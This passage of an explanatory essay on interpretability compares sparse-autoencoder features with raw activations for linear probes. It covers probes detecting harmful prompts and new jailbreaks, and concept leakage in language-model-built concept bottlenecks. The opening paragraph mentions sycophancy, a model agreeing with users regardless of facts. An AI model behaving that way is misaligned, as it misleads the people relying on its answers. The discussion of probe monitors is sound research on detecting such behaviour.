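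A developer may accept some loss of accuracy to get a probe that is easier to interpret. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user regardless of the facts. Its probe on sparse features was less accurate than its probe on raw activations, but it had a few large weights, while the raw probe's weights were all close to zero. Thousands of small weights can add up to a large effect, as with the 500 opaque units in the earlier bird example, so these weights don't support the paper's interpretation that most raw activations carry less signal.

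#### Weak baselines and noisy labels

An earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for sparse features on one dataset. It took the maximum of each feature over all the words in a text, and did the same with the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks. Sparse probes that used only the last word had beaten the alternatives in 2.2% of cases, and using the maximum raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then used a better method of combining words for the raw activations, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each word. The sparse probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, which suggests that much of their apparent advantage came from using a weaker method on the raw activations.

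Errors in the labels can affect the comparison too. In a sample of 1,000 sentences from a standard collection labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On the sentences that seemed mislabelled, a single sparse feature was right far more often than logistic regression on the raw activations.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because, with only two possible labels, a classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence whenever it contradicts the label. A classifier that reproduces the labels less faithfully therefore automatically scores better on those sentences. The two classifiers were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The result still shows that part of a gain from Z can come from learning to repeat annotators'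 mistakes.

#### Names that do not fit

Sparse features are interpretable in the sense of C only if their names are accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The name "mentions of living rooms" is therefore incomplete, because the feature responds mainly to English.

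Other features are active so often that they are hard to name. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a feature dense if it is active more than 10% of the time, and argues that such features are meaningful. But a feature can have a meaningful role in the network and still be hard for a person to interpret. A developer who puts dense features in C is counting part of the opaque input as interpretable, which makes the remaining gain from Z look smaller.

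### Signal in the reconstruction error

A more direct way to look for lost signal is to train one linear probe on the raw activations and another on the autoencoder's reconstruction. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained both to recognise prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The final test used different collections of prompts, new jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying) and harmless requests that looked dangerous.

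The probe on the raw activations was almost perfect everywhere, with an AUC of at least 0.999. These are its leads over the probe on the reconstruction:

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Different collections and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On new prompts of the same kind, the error term seems to contain almost nothing useful. On the unfamiliar prompts, the lead is about 27 times as large for the original autoencoder. The opposite happens when Z contributes a shortcut. Several cues probably identify harmful prompts in the training data, so losing one of them in the reconstruction matters little until the others stop working.

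The autoencoder may also reconstruct unfamiliar prompts less accurately. Consistent with this, further training on conversations reduced the lead by about a fifth, although Smith and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures. Training the reconstruction probe on some of the unfamiliar prompts would help separate the two explanations. If it then matched the raw probe, that would mean the reconstruction had kept the information and the first probe had learned the wrong weights.

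A probe on the full list of sparse features, f, might also recover some of the loss, because any linear rule on the reconstruction is a linear rule on f, but not vice versa. The lead therefore measures what the reconstruction lacks, which may be more than what f lacks.

Smith and colleagues also tried probes with up to 50 sparse features. Probes with five or more nearly matched the raw probe on familiar prompts but transferred less well to unfamiliar ones. In the discussion of the post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that this doesn't show a flaw in autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into readable features might not make a probe with few features generalise better. His objection is convincing for those probes but less convincing for the reconstruction result, which doesn't depend on limiting the number of features.

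#### The size of the error

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an autoencoder's squared error measures the distance between original and reconstructed activation vectors, not whether a label can still be predicted. If activations vary little along a direction that determines the label, the autoencoder can drop that direction with almost no increase in error.

*ReSAE* (2026) describes autoencoders at several layers, each of which learns only what a linear function of the previous reconstruction cannot predict. In two language models, these autoencoders explained less of the variation in activations than standard ones, but replacing the activations with the new autoencoders' reconstructions preserved the models' next-word predictions better.

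*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, reports that a linear function of the activations can predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector and more than 90% of its length. This suggests that the autoencoder's dictionary lacks some simple directions, which a linear probe on the raw activations could use. It doesn't show that the error predicts any label, because the error is always a function of the activations.

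*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones. The clinical autoencoders had a smaller reconstruction error, and less of that error was linearly predictable. Raw activations may therefore add more to a classifier built on general-purpose features than to one built on features learned from the kind of text it will process.

The error could also help a classifier without adding any information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report on an AI Safety Camp project, considers the hypothesis that the error contains logical combinations of simpler features. If so, the error could help a linear classifier as in the earlier XOR example. The project's linear probes on the error gave inconclusive results.

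Some designs give the opaque part a separate path from the start. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* adds a 24-dimensional linear channel alongside the sparse features of Gemma-2-2B. This removed up to 84% of the dense features and improved probes that use few features. The channel resembles the side channel in a hybrid classifier, and moving dense structure into it seems to make the remaining features more specific. A user who needs a complete explanation would still have to measure what the 24 dimensions add to the prediction.

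### Readable properties of the text

Hand-defined linguistic features, such as sentence length, punctuation or the share of pronouns, don't require a dictionary. A researcher can compute them exactly and then test whether an embedding of the same text adds information. It probably will if there are only a few features.

Such counts also help expose shortcuts. One task in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues was to tell text written by people from text written by a language model. A sparse feature with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Adding the last character to C would remove the part of the embedding's gain that comes from this artifact. Removing the last character from every text and recomputing the embedding would be a stronger test, because it also works if the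 classifier combines the character with other cues.

Smith and colleagues had a similar problem. In an early version of their data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature for question marks separated the two classes well. They found this by reading the names of the best sparse features, then made the formatting more uniform. By exposing this flaw, the readable features may have contributed to the raw probe's excellent results on unfamiliar prompts, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also reveal such flaws.

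### Concepts chosen or scored by a language model

Language models can now supply the concepts. This saves annotation but creates new ways for information about the label to enter C. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck for news articles with photographs. They asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet for concepts that would help distinguish the target classes (sports, music, food and technology). The final list had 195 concepts, including "championships" and "athletic performance".

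Two embedding networks, rather than Claude, scored the articles. They measured how similar each text and photograph was to the name of each concept, and the researchers added the two scores. The scores did not directly use the articles' labels, but the class names had shaped the list of concepts. For example, "championships" is nearly a synonym for "sports", so its score is partly a prediction of the class.

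The scores may also predict well simply because there are so many of them, as with the 527 ConceptNet descriptions. Repeating the experiment with 195 unrelated phrases would test this.

Moreau and colleagues compared several concept models with an opaque classifier on articles, on text alone and on 15 species from CUB. The number in brackets is concept-task leakage:

| Model | AG News (text only) | News with photographs | CUB |
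|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque classifier | 90.6% | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| Label predictor trained on the annotated scores | 86.6% (0.028) | 97.3% (0.027) | 66.2% (0.032) |
| Side channel during training only | 91.0% (0.244) | 98.3% (0.377) | 70.2% (0.029) |
| Leakage penalty | 90.6% (0.005) | 97.7% (0.005) | 79.3% (0.026) |

On AG News, the opaque classifier leads the first concept model by four points and trails the second slightly. The second model's concept scores contain far more label information than the annotated scores do, so its lead isn't good evidence that opaque features add nothing. The side channel was supposed to absorb the information that the concepts lack, but some of it evidently still got into the scores.

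The model with the penalty matches the opaque classifier on AG News with hardly any measured leakage. The concepts may be sufficient, but the measure can miss leakage in two ways. First, it counts only label information beyond that in the annotated scores, so it leaves out any that entered when Claude chose the concept names and the embedding networks scored them. Second, the penalty pushes each predicted concept to hold as much label information as its annotated version without controlling where that information comes from, so leakage could stay hidden, as in the earlier example with a score of zero.

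Changing the label predictor also reduced leakage. Moreau and colleagues replaced the usual linear layer with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and adds the results. On the news articles, this halved the error in the concept scores and cut leakage by 30%, while accuracy barely changed. Part of the leakage had apparently compensated for a label predictor that was too simple. The new layer still can't represent XOR, because it processes each concept separately before adding.

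Correcting the concept scores consistently improved the model with the penalty but made the one with the temporary side channel worse. This is independent evidence that the penalised model uses its concept scores much as intended. However, the "true" values used in the corrections were similarity scores rather than people's judgements, so these values could themselves add label information.

The bird dataset, CUB, has no written descriptions, so the researchers generated them from each bird's annotated attributes, and the text input contains the concepts almost word for word. If the attributes came from the usual majority vote within each species, the text also gives the species' typical attributes, which a birdwatcher's photograph would not. The opaque classifier's 12-point lead over the best concept model may therefore partly reflect how well each model processes the generated text.

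#### When the language model answers the questions

The risk is greater if a language model reads each text and answers questions about it. Even if the prompt omits the label, the model can infer it from the text and let it influence the answers. Suppose half of all restaurant reviews are negative, and 40% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones complain about slow service. Correct answers about whether a review complains about slow service then provide an average of 0.14 bits of information about the label. If the model also wrongly answers "yes" for a fifth of the negative reviews that don't mention slow service, because they sound dissatisfied, its answers are still right 94% of the time, but they now provide 0.22 bits.

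Together, the answers to 20 such questions could reveal a review's overall tone almost as well as an embedding does. The embedding would then seem to add nothing, even if the correct answers left out much of what makes a review negative. To check for this, people can answer the same questions for a few hundred reviews without seeing the ratings. If adding the language model's answers to the people's answers improves predictions of the rating, either the model's answers contain information that the questions did not ask for, or the people made mistakes that the model avoided. Reading the reviews on which the people and the model disagree usually shows which explanation is correct.
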